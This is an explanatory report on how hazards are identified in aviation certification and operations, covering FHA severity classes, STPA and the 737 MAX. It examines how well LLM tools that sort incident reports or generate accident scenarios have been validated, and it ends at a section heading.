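# AI Hazard Identification in Aviation Safety Assessments, and the Risk of Using It Without Validation

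## How hazards are identified in aviation safety assessments

An aviation safety assessment is a documented case that an aircraft, or the way an organisation operates it, is safe enough. It starts from a list of hazards, which are conditions that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Engineers, pilots and safety managers have traditionally written that list themselves, using experience, accident records and methods for examining a design piece by piece. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in answer to a prompt. AI tools sort incident reports, propose accident scenarios and draft hazard analyses from a description of a system. To rely on the output, an assessor needs validation, which is evidence that the output is good enough for its intended use. How good it has to be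 depends on what happens to the list afterwards.

Aviation needs lists of hazards in two settings. Before a new type of aircraft enters service, its maker has to satisfy a certification authority that the design is safe. Once it is in service, airlines, airports and other operators look for hazards in their daily work. The two settings have separate documents. The main industry standard for certification, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A, 2023), does not cover aircraft already in service.

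### Certification: from functions to the final assessment

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the systems of large aeroplanes under rule 25.1309. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one accepted way of meeting the rule. Two SAE standards give the details: ARP4754 covers development and ARP4761 covers safety assessment. According to Aerospace America, people in the trade call ARP4754 the "what to do book" and ARP4761 the "how to do it" book. SAE issued the current versions, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, in December 2023.

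A safety assessment begins with the functions an aircraft must perform, such as holding cabin pressure, showing the crew their airspeed, and decelerating on the ground. Analysts ask how each function could fail. It might stop altogether, work only partly, operate at the wrong time, or fail without anyone noticing. Each answer is a failure condition, which is a state of the aircraft that is caused by one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people on board. The analysts then classify each failure condition by the severity of its worst credible effect. This step is called the functional hazard assessment (FHA). The FAA wants it done early in the design, before any detailed safety analysis, and updated as the design changes.

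According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, the 1996 edition had a single FHA, which ARP4761A splits into an aircraft-level assessment and a system-level assessment. Analysts can do the aircraft-level assessment before anyone has decided which systems will perform which function.

The severity class determines the safety objective, and the designers then propose an architecture to meet it, including the number of hydraulic circuits and computers and the choice of sensors. Analysts check the proposal in a preliminary system safety assessment, often with fault trees, which are diagrams that work down from a failure condition to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Other analysts look for a common cause, such as a burst tyre or a shared power supply, that could disable several supposedly independent parts together. Once the design is final, the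 system safety assessment repeats the analysis with real failure rates and test results, and an aircraft safety assessment covers all the systems together to determine whether the whole aeroplane meets its objectives.

These are the classes and what follows from each:

| Severity class | Worst credible effect | Target: average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |
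| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Order of 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possible injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
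| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and no single failure may cause it | A |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, on average. If 1,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 60 million hours, and the expected number of occurrences over its lifetime is 0.06.

The 10⁻⁹ target for each catastrophic failure condition on the hazard list rests on a guess about how long the list is. According to the FAA, the British authority that certified Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Adding up the probabilities of all of them for each design proved impractical, so the authority assumed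 that an aircraft has at most one hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA still uses the number because service experience has been acceptable, but it warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

Probabilities are well suited to parts that break at random but poorly suited to software, because software faults are mistakes in the requirements or code and are present from the first flight. Nobody can test every state of a complex system either. Developers therefore work to a development assurance level (last column above), which sets how rigorously they must plan, review, test and document their work. Level A is the strictest. The levels come from ARP4754B, although the details of assigning them are now in ARP4761A.

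### The wheel brakes of an airliner

Safety engineers have long used aircraft wheel brakes as their practice example. The first edition of ARP4761 works through a brake system, and *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2014) analyzes another SAE brake example using mathematical proof techniques.

The function is "decelerate on the ground". Two of its failure conditions illustrate the process: total loss, where the crew knows that the brakes have failed, and loss without warning, which the crew discovers after touchdown.

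An airliner without brakes will probably leave the runway, so the severity of each failure depends on how the authorities rate a runway excursion. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), from a group of the American, European, Brazilian and Canadian certification authorities, describes the FAA's policy that an uncontrolled excursion is catastrophic at around 30 knots or faster and hazardous below that, unless the applicant can justify another classification. A crew that knows in flight that the brakes have failed can divert to the longest runway within reach, plan on reverse thrust and have fire engines waiting. If the aircraft still runs off the end, it should do so slowly, so total loss with warning is classified as hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷ and level B. Without a warning, the crew lands on a runway they chose for an aircraft with working brakes and goes off the end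 fast, so the loss is classified as catastrophic, with a target of 10⁻⁹ and level A.

These ratings are for landing. During a rejected take-off the aircraft cannot divert and a warning helps little, so a real FHA would list that phase separately and probably give it the higher class. The authorities have disagreed about the rating. Some graded excursions by speed, while others treated any uncontrolled excursion as potentially dangerous. The issue was raised in December 2017, and they reached a common practice in November 2024. Neither approach requires applicants to consider what lies beyond the runway, although that greatly affects who survives.

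The second failure condition also constrains the architecture. Suppose the designers can show that the brakes fail totally no more than once in 10⁷ hours. If the warning fails to appear in one of every hundred such cases, the combined probability is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and they would not be if the brakes and the warning shared a power supply. A warning that can fail undetected and stay broken for many flights needs a failure probability below one in a hundred. The FAA wants designers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical. Otherwise, it accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could go unnoticed is no more than 1 in 1,000. It also treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, which it classifies as major unless the applicant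 can show otherwise.

Failures that affect more than one function need particular care. A single brake failure that only lengthens the stopping distance falls under a separate brake rule, which limits that distance to twice the normal braked distance. But if a broken hydraulic line also affects the ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wing after landing, the failure falls under 25.1309. An analyst who studied only the brakes could miss the effect on the spoilers.

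### Operations: the safety management system

The airline that buys the aircraft also has to deal with particular runways, weather, mechanics and crews, which the designers could treat only in general terms. It uses a safety management system (SMS), an organised process for finding and controlling hazards in daily operations. The SMS draws on reports from pilots, mechanics and ground staff, and on the data that aircraft record on every flight. American crews can also report in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Safety staff enter the hazards they find in a log, rate the risk of each by severity and likelihood, choose controls and then check whether the controls work.

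Suppose four crews in a month report weak braking on the same runway after rain, and flight data confirm that their aircraft slowed later than usual. The airline adds the hazard to its log. An overrun could be severe, and the airline can use the data to estimate roughly how often conditions come close to one. It might require a larger landing margin on that runway in the wet and ask the airport to remove rubber deposits, then monitor whether late decelerations become rarer. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, provides a template for this last stage in *Runway Excursion*, a companion to its safety management manual. The template includes objectives, indicators and targets.

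Safety assessments for operations and for certification use some of the same severity terms, which can be misleading. An FAA severity scale for operations, reproduced by the National Academies, runs from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic), with "minor", "major" and "hazardous" in between. But its ratings also cover disruption to the airport, so a taxiway closure counts as a minor effect. A person or tool that transfers a rating between operations and certification therefore changes its meaning.

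An SMS can find a hazard that the certification analysts never thought of. Usually something has to happen first.

### Three methods for finding what could go wrong

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team takes a drawing of the system and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part or flow, asking whether the resulting deviation could happen and what it would do. For brake pressure, "no" means the aircraft does not slow down, "more" means locked wheels and burst tyres, and "late" means a longer landing roll. The guide words help the team avoid skipping dull combinations, but how the team interprets each combination still depends on its members.

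Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes a generic procedure in which analysts list the ways each component or function can fail, such as a bearing cracking, and trace the causes and effects. They score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. On ten-point scales, a brake valve that sticks shut might score 9 × 2 × 6 = 108 and rank above a worn seal at 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. The FAA considers an exhaustive part-by-part analysis impractical for modern electronics, and analysts treat whole functional blocks as the units that fail.

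System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control and interaction as well as broken parts. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson describes it as a relatively new technique with a broader model of what causes accidents. Thomas of MIT argues that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, software errors and components that interact badly. STPA analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, to what, and on what feedback. They then examine each command for unsafe control actions (UCAs), which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. For brakes, one UCA is a missing brake command after touchdown, and another is braking after V1, the speed beyond which the crew must continue the take-off. In *Applying Systems Thinking to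 Safety Requirements*, Leveson gives an example of a traditional requirement, which would keep the probability of inadvertent braking of all wheels after V1 below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. STPA analysts ask how a system could give that command when nothing in it has failed. Experts from American, European and Brazilian authorities, ICAO and NASA have tried the method on real systems in an FAA-sponsored project.

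### What human analysts miss

Two accidents show why the causes of a failure condition can be harder to find than the condition itself. In 2008 a Learjet 60 burst a tyre during take-off in South Carolina. Thomas's *STPA intro* reports that debris damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the control computer registered the aircraft as airborne. The computer then ignored the pilots' command for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. The aircraft was wrecked even though the control system worked as its designers intended. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, describes an Airbus A320 whose software blocked reverse thrust until each main gear leg carried 6.3 tons and the wheels turned at 72 knots or more. An unusual landing did not meet those conditions, so the reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. The pilots could not override the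 software, and the aircraft overran and caught fire. Both aircraft partly lost the function "decelerate on the ground". A component-by-component analysis might well list the burst tyre but not connect it to the increase in forward thrust.

Such cases are the argument for STPA, which a group at MIT compared directly with ARP4761 by applying it to that standard's own wheel-brake example. The group concluded that STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations (*A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 mailing-list exchange). Replying in the same exchange, Ladkin (2014) accepted that traditional methods need improvement and that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. That caution seems right, because a printed example exists to teach the method, and a full team certifying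 a real aircraft would presumably have found more hazards. The comparison is therefore decent evidence of where the older process has gaps, but it only weakly indicates their size.

Safety assessments can miss hazards for reasons that have little to do with method, such as when someone doesn't voice a concern or nobody follows up on a known gap. In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) describe a hypothetical meeting before a flight trial where both happen. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too many tasks at once, but he is unsure whether this is a safety matter and says nothing. The managers know that an operating specification is missing, but nobody has followed it up since the design phase.

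The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case, and investigators have examined its safety assessment in detail. Its MCAS software moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). False readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

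Boeing's functional hazard assessment listed uncommanded operation of MCAS and classed it as major in the normal flight envelope. Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if necessary, follow a procedure they knew by heart. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), Boeing's engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would and watching the pilots respond, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. In a real aircraft, the same reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and brings up airspeed and altitude alerts. The accident crews therefore faced several alarms at once,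 and they did not react as the assessment assumed. Indonesia's accident investigators, in their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, found that the assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. They added that a condition classed as major did not require a second sensor input.

The list therefore included the failure condition but not how it would actually arise or look from the cockpit. In 2020, after the crashes, Congress called for manufacturers to document failure modes and pilot response times clearly, and the FAA's 2024 circular carries out that instruction. Under the circular, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise an indication and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and should consider what happens if crews do not. The FAA also concedes that assigning a probability to crew error is not currently feasible.

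Reviewers could at least dispute Boeing's entry for MCAS, but they have no entry to dispute when a hazard is left out, and the later steps analyse only what is on the list. The severity class, probability target, assurance level and fault tree all attach to an entry in the FHA, and an airline rates and controls only the hazards in its log. Common-cause analyses and flight tests sometimes reveal a failure that nobody foresaw, but neither is a systematic second search for missing functions and failure conditions. If the brake analysts leave out "loss without warning", the designers will build the brakes to a probability target of 10⁻⁷ and every calculation will be correct, but nobody will have analysed how often the warning fails.

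## Sorting incident reports to find hazards

Airlines and regulators look for hazards in incident reports. The ASRS database gained 70,829 reports between January 2009 and July 2022, according to *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (Tikayat Ray, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). Two analysts screen each incoming report, which can take five working days. If a report needs further analysis, they code it by hand, choosing from fixed lists of causes and contributing factors.

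Software can sort incident reports into categories that analysts have written, which produces a count for each category. It can also group and search reports by meaning, without preset categories, which gives analysts a chance to notice something nobody had thought to count.

### The FAA's report-mapping tool

In ICAO's *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024), the FAA described a prototype that uses fixed categories. The United States presented the paper to a regional ICAO meeting in Bangkok that November. The agency wanted to feed past incidents into its risk models, but it normally lacks the money and staff to have experts read thousands of reports.

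The tool starts from a model of how a type of accident develops. The model's nodes are precursors (events that can lead towards an accident) and barriers (people, equipment or procedures that can stop one). For each node, the developers write a statement that is either true or false of a given incident. Each statement has to be specific and make sense by itself, with acronyms expanded and jargon explained where necessary. The developers check the statements directly under the same node for gaps and overlaps, and revise them after trials on many reports. An LLM then reads a report and answers true or false to the statements, justifying each answer, until it has traced the most likely path through the model.

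Take an invented report from the crew of a regional jet. Landing at night in light fog, they saw amber lights on the runway from about 200 feet and went around. The airport told them afterwards that a maintenance driver had turned onto the runway one junction too early. With a simple model of runway collisions, the LLM might give these answers:

| Node | Statement | Answer | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
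| Precursor | A ground vehicle other than an aircraft entered the runway without authorisation | True | A maintenance driver turned onto the runway by mistake |
| Cause of the precursor | The driver was mistaken about the vehicle's position | True | The driver turned one junction too early |
| Cause of the precursor | The driver misunderstood a controller's instruction | False | The report describes a wrong turn |
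| Barrier | A controller detected the vehicle and corrected the situation | False | The crew saw the lights and went around |
| Barrier | The flight crew detected the vehicle and avoided it | True | The crew went around |
| End state | The aircraft struck the vehicle | False | The aircraft climbed away |

On this path, a wrong turn puts a vehicle on the runway, the controller misses it, and the crew catches it. Anyone could learn this by reading the report. The tool becomes useful when the FAA maps thousands of reports onto the same model and can find how often each precursor occurs, which barriers fail most often, and what share of incidents end in a collision, a near miss or nothing at all. Experts working by hand could estimate those shares only from the sample they had time to read. The FAA also hopes to look for the same precursors in data from normal flights, where it could see barriers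 succeed as well as fail.

A fixed model limits which hazards the tool can find, because the tool can only assign reports to existing nodes. The FAA's remedy is to have analysts look for reports at the same node that share characteristics, and extend the model when they find them. For example, if forty reports were assigned to "mistaken about the vehicle's position" and most mentioned the same repainted junction, an analyst could add a node for confusing markings. This seems a sensible way to catch a common problem that the model's designers overlooked, but it is less likely to catch a hazard that has so far produced only one report.

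### How the FAA checks the mapping

One of the FAA's two checks starts with a known path through the model. An LLM-powered generator writes a realistic but fictional report to fit the path, and the developers vary its length, location, severity and amount of jargon. The mapping tool then processes the report, and the developers review any case where the resulting path differs from the original. They can generate as many reports as they like and know the correct path for each one.

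The generated reports are probably more helpful than pilots' reports, which weakens the check. If the generator's input says that a controller failed to notice a vehicle, its report will probably mention the controller, but a real crew may never have known what the controller saw. The known paths also come from the model, so the check cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the model.

For the other check, experts review a random sample of real mappings and their written justifications, and the developers use the experts' comments to improve the tool. According to the FAA, the justifications let an expert review a mapping without knowing the risk model in depth. That saves time, but an expert who reads only the justification will not notice a detail that the LLM ignored. Random samples also often miss errors in rare types of report. If the tool always misplaces a type that makes up one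 report in 500, a random sample of 100 has about an 82% chance of containing no reports of that type.

The FAA claims significant improvements in efficiency and consistency, but the paper for ICAO gives no accuracy figures, such as the share of fictional reports assigned the right path or the share of sampled mappings the experts rejected. Another authority could copy the method from the paper but would not know how far to trust the counts.

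### Three pitfalls in the mapping

The FAA points out that the company that owns a public LLM can change it without warning, and the same report may then be processed differently. It recommends that organisations host a model whose version they control, even if a better one is available elsewhere. This matters particularly when the tool is used to track trends. Suppose reports of vehicles on runways rise by a fifth in the month of a model update. The analyst would have to run the old reports through the new model to tell whether drivers are making more mistakes or the model is classifying them differently.

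LLMs can also take a statement too literally. In the FAA's trials, they counted an aircraft on a runway as a "vehicle on the runway" and the people inside it as "people on the runway". With a carelessly worded statement, they would count every normal landing as an incursion. This is why the precursor in the invented example refers to "a ground vehicle other than an aircraft". Such a mistake is fairly easy to spot because the counts would be far too high. Developers can fix it by rewriting one sentence, but they need to know how pilots and controllers write.

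The third pitfall, which is harder to see in the output, is that an LLM may draw a conclusion from something a report leaves out. In the FAA's example, an LLM is asked whether air traffic control detected and corrected an unauthorised use of the runway, and it may answer even though the report never mentions air traffic control.

The table above contains this error. The crew's report does not mention a controller, so "false" is a guess. The controller may have spotted the truck and been calling the driver on another frequency. One wrong answer does little harm, but the same error repeated over many reports can change the conclusion. Suppose the tool maps 400 such reports and records that controllers failed to catch the vehicle in 240 of them, or 60%. If 150 of those 240 reports never mention a controller, only 90 of the remaining 250 reports describe a failure, or 36%. A safety manager who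 saw the first figure might spend money on equipment for the tower when better signs for drivers would have done more good. Allowing a third answer, "not stated", would help if the LLM used it reliably.

### ChatGPT and the analysts' own labels

In the 2023 study, Tikayat Ray and colleagues compared an LLM with human analysts. They used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and 9,984 ASRS reports in which analysts had named human factors as the main problem. For each report, the model wrote a short summary, chose from twelve human-factors issues such as fatigue or distraction, named who was responsible, and explained its choices.

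ChatGPT's precision for human-factors issues was 0.61, meaning that when it named an issue, the analysts had named it too about 61% of the time. For finding hazards, the issues it missed matter more. ChatGPT assigned almost every issue less often than the analysts did, which lowered its recall, the share of real issues that a tool finds. In the most common type of disagreement, it assigned no issue at all. It matched the analysts more than 40% of the time on only four issues: communication breakdown, fatigue, situational awareness and training.

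ChatGPT rarely used the category "human–machine interface", which covers problems between people and the equipment they operate. In one report, a crew had flown with the wrong navigation database installed. The analyst attributed this to the interface and to the pilots' situational awareness, while ChatGPT labelled it a training problem. Both readings are defensible, but they lead to different remedies. If an airline counted hundreds of such reports under training, it might retrain pilots without checking whether the equipment made the mistake easy to make. The assessors of the 737 MAX misjudged a broadly similar problem.

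The analysts' labels are also imperfect. Tikayat Ray and colleagues cite earlier research in which six trained people labelled incident reports and disagreed a great deal. Some categories overlap, so one analyst might record tiredness as "fatigue" and another as "physiological – other". Part of the gap between 0.61 and 1 therefore reflects the labels, but measuring how much would require several analysts to label the same reports. The choice of reports probably raised the score, because analysts had already identified human factors as the main problem in every one. This gave the model few chances to find a human-factors issue where none existed.

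ASRS has no dedicated field for who was responsible, so the model's answers to that question could not be compared with one. The researchers read about 1% of the reports and found the model's reasoning sound. They also found that a summary can repeat a reporter's mistake. One reporter had expanded RON as "routine overnight" instead of "remain overnight", and ChatGPT copied the error.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the 0.61 figure should not be taken as the accuracy of a current model. Research has also grown quickly since then. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 studies of AI in operational safety, 54 of which dealt with accidents or incidents. The first LLM study in the review appeared in 2022, and by 2024 LLMs featured in about 28% of that year's 46 studies. A newer model would not remove the difficulty with the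 labels, because if the analysts disagree, a model that matches one of them perfectly will still disagree with another.

### Searching without fixed categories

NASA researchers built the Manager for Intelligent Knowledge Access (MIKA) for engineers who want to learn from old reports but do not yet know what to look for. In *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, Irshad and Walsh (2024) used it on records from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). They downloaded 6,501 records of accidents and incidents since the start of 2020 and kept the 3,826 that included a written probable cause.

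MIKA's language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Software then groups texts with similar vectors into topics and describes each topic by its most typical phrases. It found 260 topics in the aviation records. Experts read the phrases, discarded topics that were unclear or unrelated to human error, and merged the remaining 83 into 25 themes. For each theme they wrote up to three questions, such as what causes pilots to exceed the angle of attack. They read the five records that MIKA found closest in meaning to each question, and went back to the full investigation report when they needed more detail. They identified 14 types of human error and, for most of them, described how conditions such as stress and distraction combine to produce the error.

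This approach can find a theme that no one had written a category for, which the FAA's tool can do only indirectly. But it can miss hazards in other ways. Irshad and Walsh wanted relatively common themes, so they required a topic to appear in at least three records. An accident that had happened only once could not form a topic, however instructive it was. The experts then discarded about two thirds of the topics, including one made up of phrases about wet grass runways and pilots' decisions, which they rejected for poor quality. That may well have been right for a study of human error, since the phrases are hard to interpret, but an analyst listing hazards for a small airfield would want to know about wet grass.

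The experts also filled gaps in the NTSB reports, which often did not explain why a pilot had made an error. Irshad and Walsh recorded high workload as a contributing condition if an accident happened during take-off or landing, even when the report did not mention it, and high stress if a pilot faced a sudden emergency. These inferences are reasonable, and the two researchers disclose them, but a count of "high workload" in the results would partly be a count of take-off and landing accidents. The FAA warns about LLMs filling gaps in much the same way.

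Irshad and Walsh accept that the results may be incomplete and rely on experts to add what is missing. They had no independent list of errors to measure recall against. They also applied the method to 2,979 railway records, which described the causes of human error in more detail, and argued that designers in one industry could use lessons from another. For example, a finding about train drivers misreading signals out of habit might help a cockpit designer, if an expert checked that the comparison made sense.

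### Asking questions of old reports

Ricketts, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Cranfield University in Britain built tools for using incident reports during the hazard meeting itself. *Integrating an incident dataset with a question and answering language model* uses British military reports, concentrating on drones. The tools are designed for the structured what-if technique, a method related to HAZOP in which a team works through prompts and asks questions such as "What if the drone loses its link?"

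They compared two ways of answering questions. An extractive model finds the reports closest to the question and copies sentences from them. The team trained one from scratch on 117,694 military incident reports and general English text, then used a public dataset and 760 question-and-answer pairs of their own to teach it to answer questions. The alternative was ChatGPT 3.5, which received relevant reports along with each question and wrote an answer in its own words. This arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to keep an LLM's answers close to recorded events, although the LLM can still add details that aren't in the reports.

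The difference is clear in the answers to a question about how rodents could damage a drone's ground control station. The extractive model returned a sentence about rodents chewing pipes, another about fibre-optic cables that had proved extremely vulnerable to rabbits and rodents, and an irrelevant one about somebody hitting a concrete pillar. ChatGPT wrote a fluent list that covered chewed wires, nests inside the equipment, corrosion from urine and blocked cooling ducts. Every item is plausible, but much of the list reads as general knowledge about rodents, and a reader cannot easily tell which items had actually happened.

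Ricketts and colleagues and the people who tried the tools preferred ChatGPT because it was easier to set up and gave fuller, more readable answers. But the fibre-optic cables, which the researchers single out as something the participants had not known about, appear in the extractive model's answer and not in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT may never have received the relevant report, since the researchers gave it only a subset of reports, with sensitive information removed. Even so, the example suggests that a fluent answer can be more pleasant to use but less informative about past events. The extractive model also returns the same sentences each time, which makes it easier for an assessor to show later where a hazard came from.

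The comparison was based on opinion. The extractive model scored only 0.29 on how closely its answers matched the wording of the correct ones, compared with 0.24 for an off-the-shelf model. The researchers reasonably argued that this measure was too strict, because an answer can be useful without matching word for word. However, they did not instead count the hazards that teams found with and without the tools. The study is therefore good evidence that practitioners find such a tool helpful, but it only weakly supports the claim that the tool makes their hazard lists more complete.

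One worry was that the tool might lead participants to read old incidents when they should be thinking about what could happen for the first time. A new design can fail in ways that no report describes. Ricketts and colleagues suggest that the team finish its own questions in each category before turning to the tool. This adds little work and protects the team's thinking about hazards that past reports don't cover. Other researchers have tried to go beyond past incidents by having LLMs write new accident scenarios from ASRS reports. The Cranfield team also ran into the FAA's problem of changing models, since ChatGPT moved from version 3.5 to 4 and then 4o while they were preparing the paper.

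### The warnings near Reagan National Airport

In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data that pointed to the danger. MarketBeat reported that March that there had been 85 near misses in the previous three years, with aircraft flying within a few hundred feet of each other. The NTSB's investigation found more than 15,000 "close proximity events" at the airport in five years, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine. The letter also says that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, told senators the agency had missed the warning partly because its staff must analyse so much data.

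Sorting by machine is an obvious remedy if the problem was the volume of reports. The FAA used AI to search the millions of reports it collects for other airports with a similar mix of helicopters and airliners, according to Fortune (2025). It focused particularly on eight cities with heavy helicopter traffic. The USDOT, the FAA's parent department, later announced that the AI tools had found similar hot spots around the country and that it had adopted additional safety protocols there.

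That use of the technology was valuable, but it was easier than foreseeing the collision. The FAA already knew which combination of traffic to search for from the accident, which had killed 67 people. Before the accident, an analyst or a tool would have had to pick out the pattern of helicopters near one airport from all the others in the data and judge it urgent. The search after the accident is not evidence that AI would have done this.

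The FAA now wants to find such patterns earlier. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has worked with the agency since 2021, when it won a contract to help engineers monitor aircraft safety data with its Foundry software, according to TravelPulse's *FAA Partners With AI Firms to Enhance Air Traffic Control Safety*. The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* reports that the agency has used Palantir to review safety data since the 2025 collision. In April 2026, Palantir told investors it was providing a data analytics tool for the FAA's aviation safety objectives (Reyner, 2026, *FAA Eyes Palantir AI to Modernize Air Traffic Control*). By June, the FAA was deploying a Palantir AI tool to predict problems with take-offs and landings, according to Politico's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026).

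Foundry combines incident databases with surface radar, positions broadcast by aircraft, and live traffic data to look for places or practices that cause more trouble than normal. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* puts the cost of the first year of development at an estimated $4 million. The article adds that Foundry looks for repeated patterns and could not have predicted a single event such as the collision between an airliner and a fire truck in New York in March 2026. That limit applies to any method that learns from accumulated incidents, including the FAA's report-mapping tool.

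The most concrete result so far comes from San Francisco. FOD News, summarising Politico's reporting, reports that Foundry flagged a cluster of alerts warning pilots of possible collisions. The alerts were linked to incorrectly applied landing procedures, and in April 2026 the FAA banned parallel landings at the airport. The account is second-hand and leaves open whether controllers or pilots had already complained. If it is accurate, then unlike in Washington, a pattern in the data led to a restriction before anyone was hurt.

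The FAA presents human review as the safeguard. Jodi Baker, a senior official in its aviation safety organisation, says that the AI is trained on the agency's own data and does not search the internet and make things up, and that people validate its reports and make the decisions. She says in Univision's *La Administración Federal de Aviación usará IA para tu vuelo* that staff used to spend hours reconciling databases that recorded the same aircraft as "Boeing 737", "B737" or "B-737", and that AI can now do this very quickly.

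Her assurance covers some errors better than others. A model using the agency's own data can still count an aircraft as a vehicle or guess what a controller did. Analysts can catch false alarms by checking the locations the tool flags, but they will not catch the locations it missed unless someone also checks a sample of those it did not flag.

Validation also cannot make an agency act. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, has criticised the FAA for ignoring statistics that later surfaced in accident investigations. FAA head Bryan Bedford largely conceded the point in testimony prepared for Congress in May 2026. He wrote that the airspace system had been giving warnings and that the problem was "a failure to translate that data into action" (Insurance Journal's *FAA Admits Failure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision* (2026)). Rocheleau had given a different explanation a year earlier,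 and which one is right affects how much AI can help. A sorting tool might have shown the FAA a trend that was lost in the volume of data, but it would have helped much less if the agency already had the warning and hadn't acted on it.

Both explanations may be partly true, and the FAA is changing its organisation as well as its software. Bedford told senators that a new office, reporting directly to him, will run a single safety management system for the whole agency. It combines hazard identification, risk analysis and mitigation tracking, replacing processes he called fragmented and ineffective.

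## Generating accident scenarios from past reports

Sorting old reports shows an airline what has already gone wrong, but a hazard list also needs events that haven't happened yet. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen (Hazards Generator), a tool that uses an LLM to propose such events from ASRS reports. A second version, HaGen+, combines the LLM with an older search method. The researchers intend both tools for operational safety work, and neither assigns severity classes or replaces the FHA.

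The researchers use "novel scenario" to mean a plausible combination of contributing factors that nobody has listed before, not an unknown kind of failure. Every analyst knows about icing and misunderstood clearances, but none may have listed the two occurring together at night with a faulty navigation display. The argument for using a machine is the number of combinations, since thirteen factors with only five possible values each would give 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion.

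### From a chosen outcome to a scenario

The analyst chooses an outcome from the ASRS categories, such as "flight crew diverted", and can add context such as the type of operator or the phase of flight. HaGen puts the outcome into a prompt of about 6,000 characters. The prompt lists fields from the ASRS form, such as weather, light, airspace and the aircraft component involved, with the permitted values for each. The LLM picks the values and writes a narrative from the point of view of someone involved, plus a short technical comment.

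As an invented example, the LLM might choose icing, night, initial approach and a malfunctioning de-icing system for a diversion scenario. It might then write that the crew noticed the ice, lost several minutes over a misunderstood clearance and diverted to a warmer airport. The narrative matters because the same factors fit more than one accident. If the misunderstanding had instead sent the aircraft into the icing, the airline would need different controls.

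The analyst receives each scenario with a plausibility score and links to the most similar ASRS reports in a set that the researchers withheld from the LLM. The links let the analyst read how real crews dealt with comparable situations, but they can't show where the scenario came from, because the LLM had no access to the linked reports. Even an absurd scenario has a most similar report, so the analyst still has to judge how close the match is.

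Neither the validity test nor the realism test in the study checks that the narrative agrees with the factors. In the paper's sample record, the two describe different events. The factors describe a climb in icing with a failed flight control computer, while the narrative is about a warning from the slats, the panels on the front edge of the wing, as the crew prepared to land. The commentary then describes a pilot who could not reduce power. This looks like an editing mistake, but an analyst who received such a scenario from the tool would not know which event to assess.

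### How the evolutionary search picks the factors

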